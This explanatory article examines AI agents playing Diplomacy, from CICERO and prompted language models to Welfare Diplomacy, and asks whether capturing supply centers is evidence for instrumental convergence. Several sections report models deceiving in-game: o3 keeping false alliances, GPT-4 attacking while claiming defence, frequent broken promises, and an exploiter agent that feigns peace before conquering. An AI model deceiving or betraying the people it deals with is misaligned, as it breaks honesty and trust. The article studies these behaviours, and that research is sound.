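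The researchers also measured how often players adopted a move that someone else had suggested and that they hadn't originally planned. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, but in only 8.6 percent of their attempts to persuade CICERO. CICERO succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade people. An ally therefore has a fairly poor chance of talking CICERO out of an attack, unless the conversation changes what CICERO expects other players to do.

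*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from CICERO to flag other players' proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### What a broken promise costs later

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considered only how its messages might affect the current turn, not how they might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

The value network has the same gap. Its inputs are the board, the latest orders and the year, but no messages. If France takes Munich, the network gives the resulting position the same value whether or not France had promised in writing to stay out. The promise affects the decision only by making the attack less likely under the imitation policy, a penalty of a point or two in the example above. CICERO's value estimates do reflect some retaliation, because people fight back in the games it was trained on and the network's inputs show who has just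 attacked whom. But they can't reflect any extra anger from Germany about the lie. CICERO can take Germany's complaint into account in its next predictions, but only after the attack.

The people who played against CICERO in the 24 games seem to have noticed something similar. They admitted to lying in 273 messages to CICERO, about 5 percent of those they sent it, and in 45 messages to each other, about 2 percent. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' belief that CICERO doesn't hold grudges.

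The format of the 2022 league probably limited how much this weakness hurt CICERO's results. Games lasted at most eight game years, and players couldn't see each other's usernames, so someone whom CICERO had betrayed couldn't recognize it in the next game. With only five minutes to negotiate, its victims also had little time to tell each other what it had done. In a longer game among players who know each other, keeping a promise to leave Munich alone could be worth far more than CICERO calculates.

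## Do language models that are only told the objective go after centers?

Researchers trained CICERO and earlier agents on Diplomacy itself, by having them copy human games, play for a score, or both. A general-purpose language model such as o3 or Claude learned from all kinds of text and then to follow instructions. To have it play Diplomacy, researchers put the rules, the position, an objective and usually some advice into a *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers. The model gets no reward for capturing a center, and nothing it does in a game changes its weights.

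These models should therefore be a better test of whether an agent seeks territory without a reward for it. But their training data almost certainly includes writing about Diplomacy, including players' advice on how to win, and the prompt may also include instructions to expand. In the published games, some models expand quickly, while others order more than half of their units to stay where they are.

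### A harness for any language model

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presents a *harness*, a program that translates between the game and a language model, so that almost any model can play full-press Diplomacy without extra training. Before each movement phase, the models exchange three rounds of messages. Each model then summarizes the talks in a private diary, updates its goals, and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

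The model chooses its orders from a text description of the board. For each unit, the description lists the neighboring provinces, the legal orders, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers that the model doesn't own, so the model doesn't have to work out where its targets are. If the model answers too late or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold.

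In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. Games ended after 1925 if nobody had won. The score was

$$\text{score}=Y_{\text{alive}}+C+W\,(25-Y_{\text{win}}),$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the last year France survived, $C$ is its number of centers, $W$ is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and $Y_{\text{win}}$ is the year of the win. The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. France would then get 35 points for surviving to the end with 10 centers, and 53 for winning with 18 centers in 1915.

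| Model playing France | Score | Points above 25 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 |

If France survived every game, the last column is its average number of centers plus any bonus for winning early. In that case, Gemma, which started with three centers, had about four after 25 game years. Its neighbors were also weak players, so strong opposition probably doesn't explain why it gained so few.

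Duffy and colleagues' published prompts don't mention the scoring formula. They state the objective as controlling 18 centers, and the instructions for writing orders add, "Nothing else will do." A model that took this literally would play as if under solo-only scoring, where 10 centers are worth no more than 3 unless they lead to 18.

### More aggressive prompts, fewer holds

Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, ordered more than half of their units to hold. Holding is sometimes right, such as when a unit is guarding a center, but a power that holds with most of its units can't grow much.

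Duffy and colleagues call their baseline prompts minimal and say they wanted to avoid biasing the models. But their standard prompt includes the goal of "world domination" and advice to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Models that held therefore did not follow this advice or pursue the objective.

The researchers then wrote three increasingly aggressive versions and measured how often Mistral-Small held.

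| Prompt | Main additions | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | A ranking of orders, with support for the model's own attacks ahead of support for allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | A warning that nearly every hold wastes a turn, and an argument that even failed attacks force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | A claim that holding never wins, a comparison of units to conquistadors, and a form on which the model must plan to capture at least one center | 24.1% |

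With the third version of the prompt, 66.1 percent of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of 10 games with the baseline prompt and nine of 10 with the third version, and took nearly twice as many centers. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

The model's weights and its objective of 18 centers were the same throughout, so the objective alone can't determine how much a model expands. But some of the extra centers must have come from better orders rather than greater willingness to attack. Version 3 also included more examples of support orders, the models' moves succeeded more often with each new version, and Mistral-Small's support orders improved. Separating the two effects would require keeping the examples fixed and changing only the encouragement.

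Version 3 is also poor evidence that language models seek territory on their own, because the model has to fill in how many centers it will capture and may not answer zero. When it captures one, it is following a direct instruction.

Some holding may come from repetition. Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from earlier turns influenced the models' new orders, and that more orders succeeded when the prompt left out this history. A model that held in spring may hold again in fall because it has just read a list of holds. This is a guess, because in this test the researchers measured the success of orders, not the number of holds.

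### Broken promises and lost nerve

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models kept their promises, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in each model's messages, and another compared those promises with the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises broken. The figures in the last column for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the other columns and the number of promises of each type.

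| Model | To stay neutral | To defend or not attack | To join an attack | To support a unit | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The researchers call these betrayal rates and suggest that models break the promises that would limit their freedom most, but inaction could explain much of the table. They counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that agreed to support an ally and then held had "betrayed" it without attacking anyone. Mistral-Small, which gave hold orders more often than any other kind in the baseline games, broke about three quarters of its promises to help. Breaking a promise of defense or non-aggression is closer to real betrayal,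 and Kimi-K2 broke about half of such promises. The rates are also rough, since repeated judgments agreed on only 84 percent of a sample of 50 messages.

Kimi-K2 also treated centers very differently in two games that Duffy and colleagues describe. As France in 1906, it threatened to invade Italy, played by Devstral-Small, unless Italy withdrew its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. Italy complied fully, but Kimi-K2 invaded anyway in 1908. In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey, and o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centers, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia then moved against Ankara too, and by fall 1905 Turkey had no centers left. These are single games, but they show that a model with a record of aggressive play may also give up centers when a stronger player asks for them.

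Allies may also restrain a model. o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army, and the researchers wondered whether this made it less likely to take centers from them. When they reran the test without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 points. This fits their idea, but Kimi-K2 may instead have played worse because it could no longer threaten other powers.

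The best-known case of restraint comes from matches among 18 models that the online publication Every streamed in June 2025, using software that Duffy had built. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes o3 as scheming and manipulating other models, and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. According to Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, and Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when refusing guaranteed its defeat.

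Neither account gives the frequency of these events, and people tend to remember the most dramatic games. But the measurements by Duffy and colleagues show a trace of the same difference. Most models came to rate the other powers as enemies as they gained centers, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception.

### Talking like a player who gains centers

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (December 2025) studied how people's messages relate to their success. They used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing.

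All eight tactics were more common in years when a player gained centers. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), and weakest for sharing personal thoughts (0.13). Even the strongest accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centers, which makes it less likely that winners talk more merely because they have more units to discuss. The messages still may not have caused the gains, because a player with a promising attack has more reason to write to a partner.

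The researchers then gave three fairly small models 1,000 situations from these games and asked for one reply to each. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and passed on information. All three had trouble matching how people reassure partners and share opinions.

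Training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centers brought all three models closer to human style. This training indirectly selects for expansion, but the models never played a game, so nobody knows whether they would have taken more centers afterwards.

### DipLLM learns from a score

The agent in *DipLLM*, from June 2025, is also a language model, but its designers trained it for the game in addition to telling it the objective. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small general model, and used positions from no-press games that DipNet had played. For each position, they trained the model to match the policy that a piKL search produced. The search was like those in Diplodocus and CICERO, and it used DipNet as the imitation policy.

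A power with 10 units and 26 options for each has about $1.4\times10^{14}$ possible sets of orders. DipLLM therefore chooses one order at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen:

$$\pi_i(a^1,\dots,a^D)=\prod_{d=1}^{D}\pi_i(a^d\mid s,a^1,\dots,a^{d-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$, and $D$ is the number of units. The model makes 10 choices, each among about 26 options, instead of one choice among trillions.

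In no-press games against a mixture of agents, DipLLM averaged a sum-of-squares score of 23.0 percent, and CICERO averaged 20.8 percent. Neither used search during play. DipLLM also did better against six CICEROs that used search than an equally strong player would. These results are weak evidence about full-press Diplomacy, for which CICERO was built, because neither agent could negotiate. DipLLM's designers claim it needed only 1.5 percent of CICERO's training data, but this figure is uncertain because they estimated CICERO's data from its hardware use.

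The most useful comparison here is between versions of the same Llama model, each playing against six copies of DipNet.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average score | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| All orders at once, without Diplomacy training | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| All orders at once, with training | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| One order at a time, without training | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| One order at a time, with training | 29.4% | 29.0% |

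DipLLM prompts its model to control the supply centers. Without training, the model was almost always eliminated when it had to write all its orders at once. Still untrained, it scored 9.9 percent when it chose them one by one from a list, and training then tripled that score. The untrained model evidently had some ability to pursue centers but couldn't use it when writing a full set of orders.

### Newer models in 2026

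*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for newer models. Each model played 10 games as each of the seven powers against copies of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Average number of centers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.70 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.16 ± 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.72 ± 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.46 ± 0.25 |

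The powers start with 3.14 centers on average, so only GPT-5.4 clearly grew. But it was playing itself, and its seven copies averaged 4.70 centers, or about 33 of the 34 on the board. Together they must have occupied almost all the neutral centers. The average doesn't measure how eagerly the copies attacked each other, because one copy's gain would be another's loss. The other three models may have been passive, or may have tried to expand and lost to GPT-5.4.

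Wu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which built up a library of reusable tactics as it played. In an example game, it received a point for taking Serbia as Austria. Training raised its average against GPT-5.4 only from 2.64 to 2.96 centers, still below the average at the start of a game.

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, June 2026) reported a "turtle" bias toward defense in Claude Opus 4.6. The model played all seven states in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, where a player wins by owning 14 of 27 centers or by having the most after 20 rounds. When it played the state of Han in 11 ordinary games, the model held with 44.3 percent of its units and moved with 45.2 percent.

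Chan considers this tendency innate, but the figures come only from Han, the smallest and weakest state on the map. A player with two or three units and strong neighbors has good reason to guard what it owns. The prompts also gave each state a historical character, which may have affected its play. Comparing the hold rates of all seven states would help separate the model's habits from the effects of Han's situation.

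In other games, the prompt also asked Han to interpret Tarot cards or a passage from the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. Chan tested these additions in 960 separate decisions, without memories of earlier games, and found no clear change in how often Han held. Giving a model something more to think about apparently doesn't make it aggressive. Duffy and colleagues' prompts, which told the model outright to attack, had a large effect, but the comparison is loose because they used different models.

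### Knowing what wins and acting on it

A passive model may simply be incompetent. It may order an impossible move, which the harness replaces with a hold, or it may not see how two armies can capture a center that one army can't. Llama played better when it could choose one order at a time, which suggests that such difficulties matter a great deal.

Incompetence can't explain all of Mistral-Small's holding, however. In the benchmark games, the game engine rejected only 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, far less than the 58.9 percent of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds. When the prompt became more insistent, Mistral-Small held with less than a quarter of its units and more of its moves succeeded, so it must already have been able to order many of those moves. The baseline prompt also included the 18-center victory condition and an instruction to expand.

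Training on a score closes this gap between knowing the objective and acting on it. DORA had no description of the objective, but every update made it more likely to choose orders that led to centers, because those orders scored well. A prompt describes the objective but doesn't train the model to pursue it, and the model's other habits, such as caution or repeating its last orders, can outweigh the description.

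Claude Opus 4 may have had a different reason for not expanding. If the accounts of Every's games are right, it could see that betraying an ally would help it and chose to keep the peace. It and o3 had the same information about how to win, but o3 deceived its allies for dozens of turns.

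## What happens when supply centers are no longer the whole score?

In the games described so far, armies don't reduce their owner's score, so an agent seeking points and an agent seeking armies would both capture the same center. Mukobi and colleagues designed Welfare Diplomacy, in which players still earn points for centers but lose points for units. Their main purpose was to test how well language models cooperate, which is hard to measure when one player's gain is always a loss for others. They also had language models play under both the standard and the new rules, which is the closest this research comes to a controlled comparison of how agents treat territory when the score changes.

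### An army that costs points

The variant makes three changes to the standard rules.

1. After each winter, a player receives *Welfare Points* equal to the number of centers it owns minus the number of units it has on the board.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, so reaching 18 centers has no special effect.
3. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as it can for itself, and there is no winner.

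If player $i$ has $C_{i,t}$ centers and $U_{i,t}$ units after the winter of year $t$, its score in a game of $T$ years is

$$W_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(C_{i,t}-U_{i,t}).$$

Players may disband any of their units in winter, even ones their centers could support. Players keep the points they have earned even if they later lose every center.

In Welfare Diplomacy, a player with five centers earns five points that year with no units, but nothing with five units. The date of a capture also matters, because a center can add a point every year it is held. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Portugal adds the same amount to France's final score whether France took it in 1901 or 1908, as long as France still owns it at the end.

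Suppose a player in a ten-year game has one unit left in the third winter. The player loses one point by keeping it through that winter. If the unit takes a center in year 4 and the player then disbands the unit, the player earns a point for the center in each of years 4 to 10, or seven points. The net gain is six points if nobody retaliates. The same raid is worth less later in the game.

| Year of capture | Cost of keeping the unit one more winter | Points from the center by year 10 | Net gain |
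|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the center was neutral, nobody else loses anything. If it belonged to another player, that player loses the seven points and may decide to rebuild. A victim that recovers the center in year 5 reduces the raider's net gain to zero. If the victim also takes one of the raider's own centers that year and keeps it, the raider ends up six points worse off than if it had disarmed. The raider therefore gains from an attack only if the victim can't or doesn't respond.

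### Disarmament that depends on a threat

The players as a group do best if they divide up the neutral centers and then disband all their units. Mukobi and colleagues programmed a benchmark policy that does this in the first year, leaving Italy with four centers and everyone else with five. Together the seven players then earn 34 points a year, the most the board allows. But a player who secretly kept an army would be surrounded by about 30 undefended centers.

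Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can still be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board. Each player starts with one unit in a home center, next to a neutral center. The neutral centers all border each other. In the first year, all players take the neutral center next to their home. They then do nothing until the winter of year $k$, when they all disband. A player has two centers and one unit before that winter, which earns one point a year, and two centers and no units afterwards, which earns two. Its total is

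$$W=T+(T-k+1).$$

In a ten-year game, every player gets 20 points if they disarm in the first winter, but only 11 if they wait until the last.

With at least six players, this plan is an equilibrium for every $k$ except $T-2$, as long as the others punish anyone who departs from it. The exception shows why they need the punishment. Suppose the players of a ten-year game agree to disarm in year 8, but one keeps its unit and builds another.

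| | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Total | Total if the game had an 11th year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who disarms as agreed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Player who cheats | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The cheat gives up two points in year 8 but owns four centers by the end of year 9. The other players have no units that year and can't build any until the winter. Their new units can limit the cheat's conquests in year 10 but can't undo them before the game ends. With another year, the other players could take all of the cheat's centers, and it would no longer benefit from cheating. If the players had agreed on year 9 instead, the cheat would have too little time to benefit.

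The same kind of threat also keeps players from disarming before the agreed winter. A player who disbands too soon gains one point, but two neighbors can then take its empty centers.

The proof shows that the punishment would work, because the other players can rebuild enough units to stop the cheat and push it back, but not that each of them would want to take part. A player loses a point a year for each new unit, so it might prefer to stay disarmed and leave the fighting to others. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that a Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to have an interest in carrying out their threats. Some players might have such an interest here, since they could keep the centers they take from the cheat.

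Centers also have a defensive use in this equilibrium. An undefended center earns points and lets its owner rebuild an army, and other players must consider that possible rebuilding before they attack.

Agreeing to disarm doesn't settle who gets which center. On a second board, two players share a neutral center, and whichever of them gives it up earns 10 points over ten years while everyone else earns 20. It is an equilibrium for either player to give it up, so the two have something to fight over even if everybody wants peace. On the real map, Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes between Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey over Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

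### GPT-4 under both sets of rules

The researchers gave language models a prompt with the rules, the position, recent orders and a summary of earlier messages. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2, Llama 2 70B and a base version of GPT-4. In most experiments, the same model played all seven powers. By default, each condition had five games, and each game lasted ten years with three rounds of messages per turn.

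They measured cooperation by the geometric mean of the seven players' points per year,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{7}\frac{W_i}{T}\right)^{1/7}.$$

This measure falls to zero if even one player earns nothing, so a group can't score well by letting some players prosper at the expense of others. The benchmark policy that disarms in the first year scores about 4.84. GPT-4 did best among the language models, and Claude 2.0 also did better than players who chose their orders at random. Many of the others did no better than random play, and Claude Instant came last.

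GPT-4 played much the same way in all five Welfare games the researchers examined. It took neutral centers, soon began to disband its units, and did not rearm. It very rarely tried to enter another player's territory, and it did not consider attacks in its written reasoning. In spring 1901 of one game, for example, Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, and Austria gave way as soon as Turkey mentioned its plans. In the first winter, France disbanded its fleet in Brest to earn points and to signal that it was peaceful.

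Under the standard rules, GPT-4 moved into occupied provinces, supported other players' attacks and proposed joint attacks on third parties. In one game, playing Germany, it attacked Brest with English support in fall 1902 while assuring France that the move was defensive. In another example, playing England, it planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack.

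To compare the two games, Mukobi and colleagues counted stolen centers in games of various lengths. A center counts as stolen if a player took it from another player, but not if it was neutral. Players stole centers at a much higher average rate in standard games than in Welfare games. But when the researchers read a few standard games closely, they found that GPT-4 fought very little compared with people in typical games.

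The new score gave the models less reason to take centers from each other, but this can only partly explain why they took fewer. A center taken from a disarmed neighbor in year 4 is still worth six points after subtracting the points spent on the unit, and GPT-4's neighbors were often disarmed. A player who cared only about its own points would have looked for such chances, and also for signs that the victim might retaliate. GPT-4 looked for neither, and its restraint was good for the group.

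### The prompts changed along with the score

GPT-4's habit of disbanding may come partly from the prompt's advice and the pleasant name of the points, as well as from the score. The Welfare prompt describes the scoring rule and tells the model to maximize its own points. It also says that a player with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of its military, and that the points represent investment in the welfare of its citizens.

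The standard prompt omits the description of the variant without replacing it. It describes the model as an expert playing Diplomacy but leaves out that 18 centers win and that centers are worth having, so GPT-4 had to rely on what it learned about the game in training for its objective. The comparison is therefore between a model given an objective and advice on how to pursue it, and a model given neither.

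The researchers changed 11 parts of the Welfare prompt, one at a time. One version removed the advice about disbanding. Another renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in controlling citizens. They tested all 11 changes only on Claude Instant, the model that had earned the fewest points. They tried some of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and report that these either made no difference or lowered welfare. That fits the idea that the wording helped the larger models cooperate, but it isn't enough to tell how much of GPT-4's disarmament came from the advice.

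Prompts can have effects of this size. Duffy and colleagues more than halved one model's hold orders by rewriting its instructions while keeping its objective of 18 centers.

Some of the peace in Welfare games was also passivity. Mukobi and colleagues illustrate their prompts with a position from fall 1903 in which six centers are still neutral. France has an army in Marseilles, next to Spain, and a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, next to Portugal. It could take both centers that turn with units it already has, which would add 16 points by the end of 1910. Instead, it announces that the army will hold and the fleet will sail to the North Atlantic. England and Germany are also leaving Norway and Sweden alone, and every unit on the board has held for two turns in a row. On average, every language model took fewer centers than the benchmark policy.

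These players passed up territory that was free, undefended and worth points. When such players also leave their neighbors' centers alone, it is hard to tell whether they are cooperating or have stopped trying to expand.

The square-root scoring rule that Mukobi and colleagues also considered would have made a cleaner comparison in some ways. Under that rule, units would not lower a player's score, so players could guard their centers with full armies. The researchers preferred Welfare Points because mutual disarmament requires more cooperation than a standoff does. But changing only the value of additional centers would make it easier to learn how the score affects the desire for territory. Besides changing that value, Welfare Diplomacy makes units lower the score and lets all players gain at once, so its effects are harder to attribute.

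### Conquering first and collecting points later

The researchers also wanted to know whether one player could take advantage of the others' trust. They built an *exploiter* that changes its policy twice during the game.

1. It starts by playing like the other GPT-4 agents, sending friendly messages and disbanding units.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years if that comes sooner, it switches to FPPI-2, DeepMind's self-play agent for standard no-press Diplomacy, which builds an army and conquers its neighbors.
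3. When it has more than ten centers, or when two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, which disbands the army and collects points.

The conquest has to be quick to score more than staying peaceful. Suppose a peaceful Germany has five centers and no units from year 4 through year 10, earning 35 points. An exploiting Germany has as many units as centers in years 4 to 6 and earns nothing. If it has 11 centers in year 7, disbands all its units and keeps every center, it earns 44 points in the last four years. If it needs one more year to finish, it earns only 33, less than it would have earned by staying peaceful.

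One exploiter was enough to profit at the expense of the other six players. The researchers measured its gain as the points per year a country earned as the exploiter minus what it earned in ordinary games. They tried England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey in that role, in one game each, and used the largest of the five gains. A single lucky game can therefore determine the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain and probably higher than the average gain. The measured gain was smaller with two exploiters. They conquered more of the map but had to share it, and the measure used the gain of the less successful one.

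Judging from the victims' responses, it almost certainly worked because the GPT-4 agents disarmed, as the equilibrium requires, but didn't carry out the punishment that sustains it. In one game, Germany had taken an English home center by spring 1905 and had just built three units. France, which had a single army in Marseilles, wrote to Germany that it was glad to see their "peaceful coexistence" continue. That winter, after Germany had taken a French home center too, Austria noted that German aggression was worrying but decided to disband its only unit. In another game, Turkey lost all its centers to Russia and still concluded that disbanding had maximized its points.

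This is the clearest case of conquest as a means in any of the Diplomacy research. While it is conquering, the exploiter gives up points it could have had by staying peaceful. Each captured center supports a new unit, but the two cancel out in the score as long as the exploiter keeps the unit, so the capture is useful mainly because the unit can help take the next center. Once the exploiter has enough territory, it disbands the army, because keeping it would only lower the score. In standard Diplomacy, one can't separate seeking centers as a resource from seeking them as score, because a player has no reason to disband an army that has served its purpose.

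But the researchers planned this strategy, choosing when the exploiter would attack and when it would stop. FPPI-2 had never played for Welfare Points, and conquered as it had learned to do in standard Diplomacy. GPT-4 played before and after the attack, and disarmed as it did in ordinary Welfare games. The exploiter therefore shows that conquering players who don't defend themselves can earn an agent more Welfare Points, but not whether an agent would discover this for itself. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the other players, and found this much less effective.

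In ordinary games, GPT-4 played against disarmed copies of itself, so it had many chances to find the plan unaided, but it did not consider rearming to exploit them. If it had, its copies would probably have done the same, and all of them would have done worse. When all seven players were exploiters, they earned less than seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

People who play Diplomacy expected something closer to the exploiter's behavior. The researchers described the variant on several online forums and asked how skilled players would approach it. The respondents, who had not played it, predicted that players would build up and expand in the early years as usual, agree to disarm more often in the middle of the game, and disband heavily near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree to disarm early on and keep their word. One described a player who conquers as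 far as a *stalemate line*, a set of positions that the other players can't break through, and then disbands the spare units to collect points for the rest of the game. These are guesses, but they suggest that GPT-4's early disarmament came more from the model and its prompt than from the rules.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2023, and later ones may be better at noticing an undefended center or an approaching army. Two later projects reuse the game. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the source of its Diplomacy environment, one of six games it uses to compare language models' skills. Its Diplomacy scenarios vary the map and the players' roles, but not the scoring rule.

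In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation. The open model Gemma 4 31B played all seven powers in games of four years, with five rounds of messages per phase and five games in each condition. When all players wrote in English, they earned many points and had few conflicts. They did worse when they couldn't send messages or could send only random ones. Mukobi and colleagues had also found that players cooperated less well without messages, so this result at least seems to hold for a newer model.

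In other games, four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a second model translating between them. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more contested provinces, with a correlation of 0.34 across 75 games. Mohammed and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause. The errors were hardly related to the players' average points.

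The study had no exploiter and no games under the standard rules, so it can't show whether the newer model would defend itself better or take more territory under a different score. The short games also made conquest less attractive. A unit that survives the first winter and takes a center in year 2 gains a net two points in a four-year game and eight in a ten-year one.

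## Can taking supply centers count as evidence of instrumental convergence?

The Welfare exploiter gave up points for several years to conquer territory that would earn more later, which resembles the behavior the instrumental convergence thesis describes. But the thesis is about agents with many different goals, and an agent that takes centers in a game that scores centers is pursuing only one. Its captures are therefore very weak evidence for the thesis.

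*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation joins. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad says, for example, that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Game records are mainly evidence about Goal Pursuit, because they show what agents do.

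### Four tests

An agent's captures would support Goal Pursuit best if they passed four tests.

1. The resource is absent from the goal. If the goal includes it, we learn only that the agent pursues its goal.
2. Agents seek the resource under several different goals. The goals have to differ in more than how much they pay for each center.
3. Optimization found the behavior. If the agent copied people, the people's goals may explain what it does.
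4. The agent stops when the resource no longer helps. An agent that wants fleets only to capture Spain should lose interest in building them once Spain is safe.

| Agent | Centers absent from the goal? | Sought under several goals? | Found by optimization? | Stops when centers no longer help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation DipNet | It had no goal of its own | No | No | Unknown |
| Self-play DipNet, FPPI-2, SearchBot, Diplodocus, CICERO | No | No | Partly | Unknown |
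| DORA | No | Two scores, both based on centers | Yes | Unknown |
| Language models told to win | No | No | No | Unknown |
| GPT-4 in Welfare Diplomacy | No | Two games, both based on centers | No | Unknown |
| Welfare exploiter | No | No | Partly | Yes, but its designers chose when |

DORA does best because it was trained without human games. The last column is mostly unknown because the situation it covers rarely arises. Under sum-of-squares scoring, another center always helps, and under the normal rules, the game ends once a player has enough centers to win.

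### Why the score weakens the evidence

The case against treating captures as evidence goes like this.

1. A capable agent usually takes whatever raises its score.
2. In every version of the game that researchers have used, centers either add to the score or make up the winning total.
3. A capable agent would therefore take centers even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false.
4. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.
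5. Captures therefore hardly support the thesis.

Probability theory makes the fourth step exact. If $H$ is the thesis and $E$ is the observation that an agent takes many centers, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-trained agent would take many centers with probability 0.99 if the thesis is true and 0.97 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.02, so someone who gave the thesis a 50 percent chance would raise that to about 50.5 percent.

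Now suppose an agent earns points only for keeping a fleet in the English Channel, and it still conquers half the map. If the probability of that is 0.8 when the thesis is true and 0.3 when it is false (both numbers are also invented), the ratio is about 2.7, and the same person would move from 50 percent to 73 percent confidence in the thesis.

Adding more agents of the usual kind adds little evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.02, would raise the person's confidence to only about 55 percent. The observations are also far from independent, because the same feature of the game explains all of them. Once we know that DipNet's self-play agent took centers for a score, we expect the same of Diplodocus.

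None of this counts against the thesis, and neither do the language models that left most of their units in place. A model that is told to own 18 centers but mostly holds is failing at its goal, so it is a poor test of what capable agents do.

### Centers as means to something else

Supply centers support units, so an agent that takes them is probably seeking a resource. But a capture can't confirm this, because centers also count as score, and an agent interested only in the score would make the same move.

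Researchers could examine the agent's estimates instead. They could give DORA's value network two positions in which every center has the same owner but France has an extra fleet in one, and measure how much the fleet adds to France's expected score. A large difference would confirm that the network values centers partly as a means, though to only one goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis claims that resources are useful for very different goals, as money is useful to people with very different plans. Something useful for only one goal, like the key to a particular door, doesn't show convergence. To find out whether supply centers are like money, we would have to see whether agents with different goals all pursue them.

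Taking centers doesn't show that they are useful for most goals, even when the scoring rule ignores the count below 18. In the two-player games, DORA earned nothing for its first ten centers if its opponent went on to win. The tenth center was still a constitutive means to winning, because it was one of the 18 that make up a win. Similarly, someone who needs 18 stamps to complete a set will buy the tenth, but this doesn't show that stamps are useful for most purposes.

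This reply doesn't apply to a center that helps a player expand but isn't one of the 18 it holds when it wins. Researchers could count such centers in the games DORA won. A high count would show that DORA used territory as a means of winning, but not that it would seek territory for other goals.

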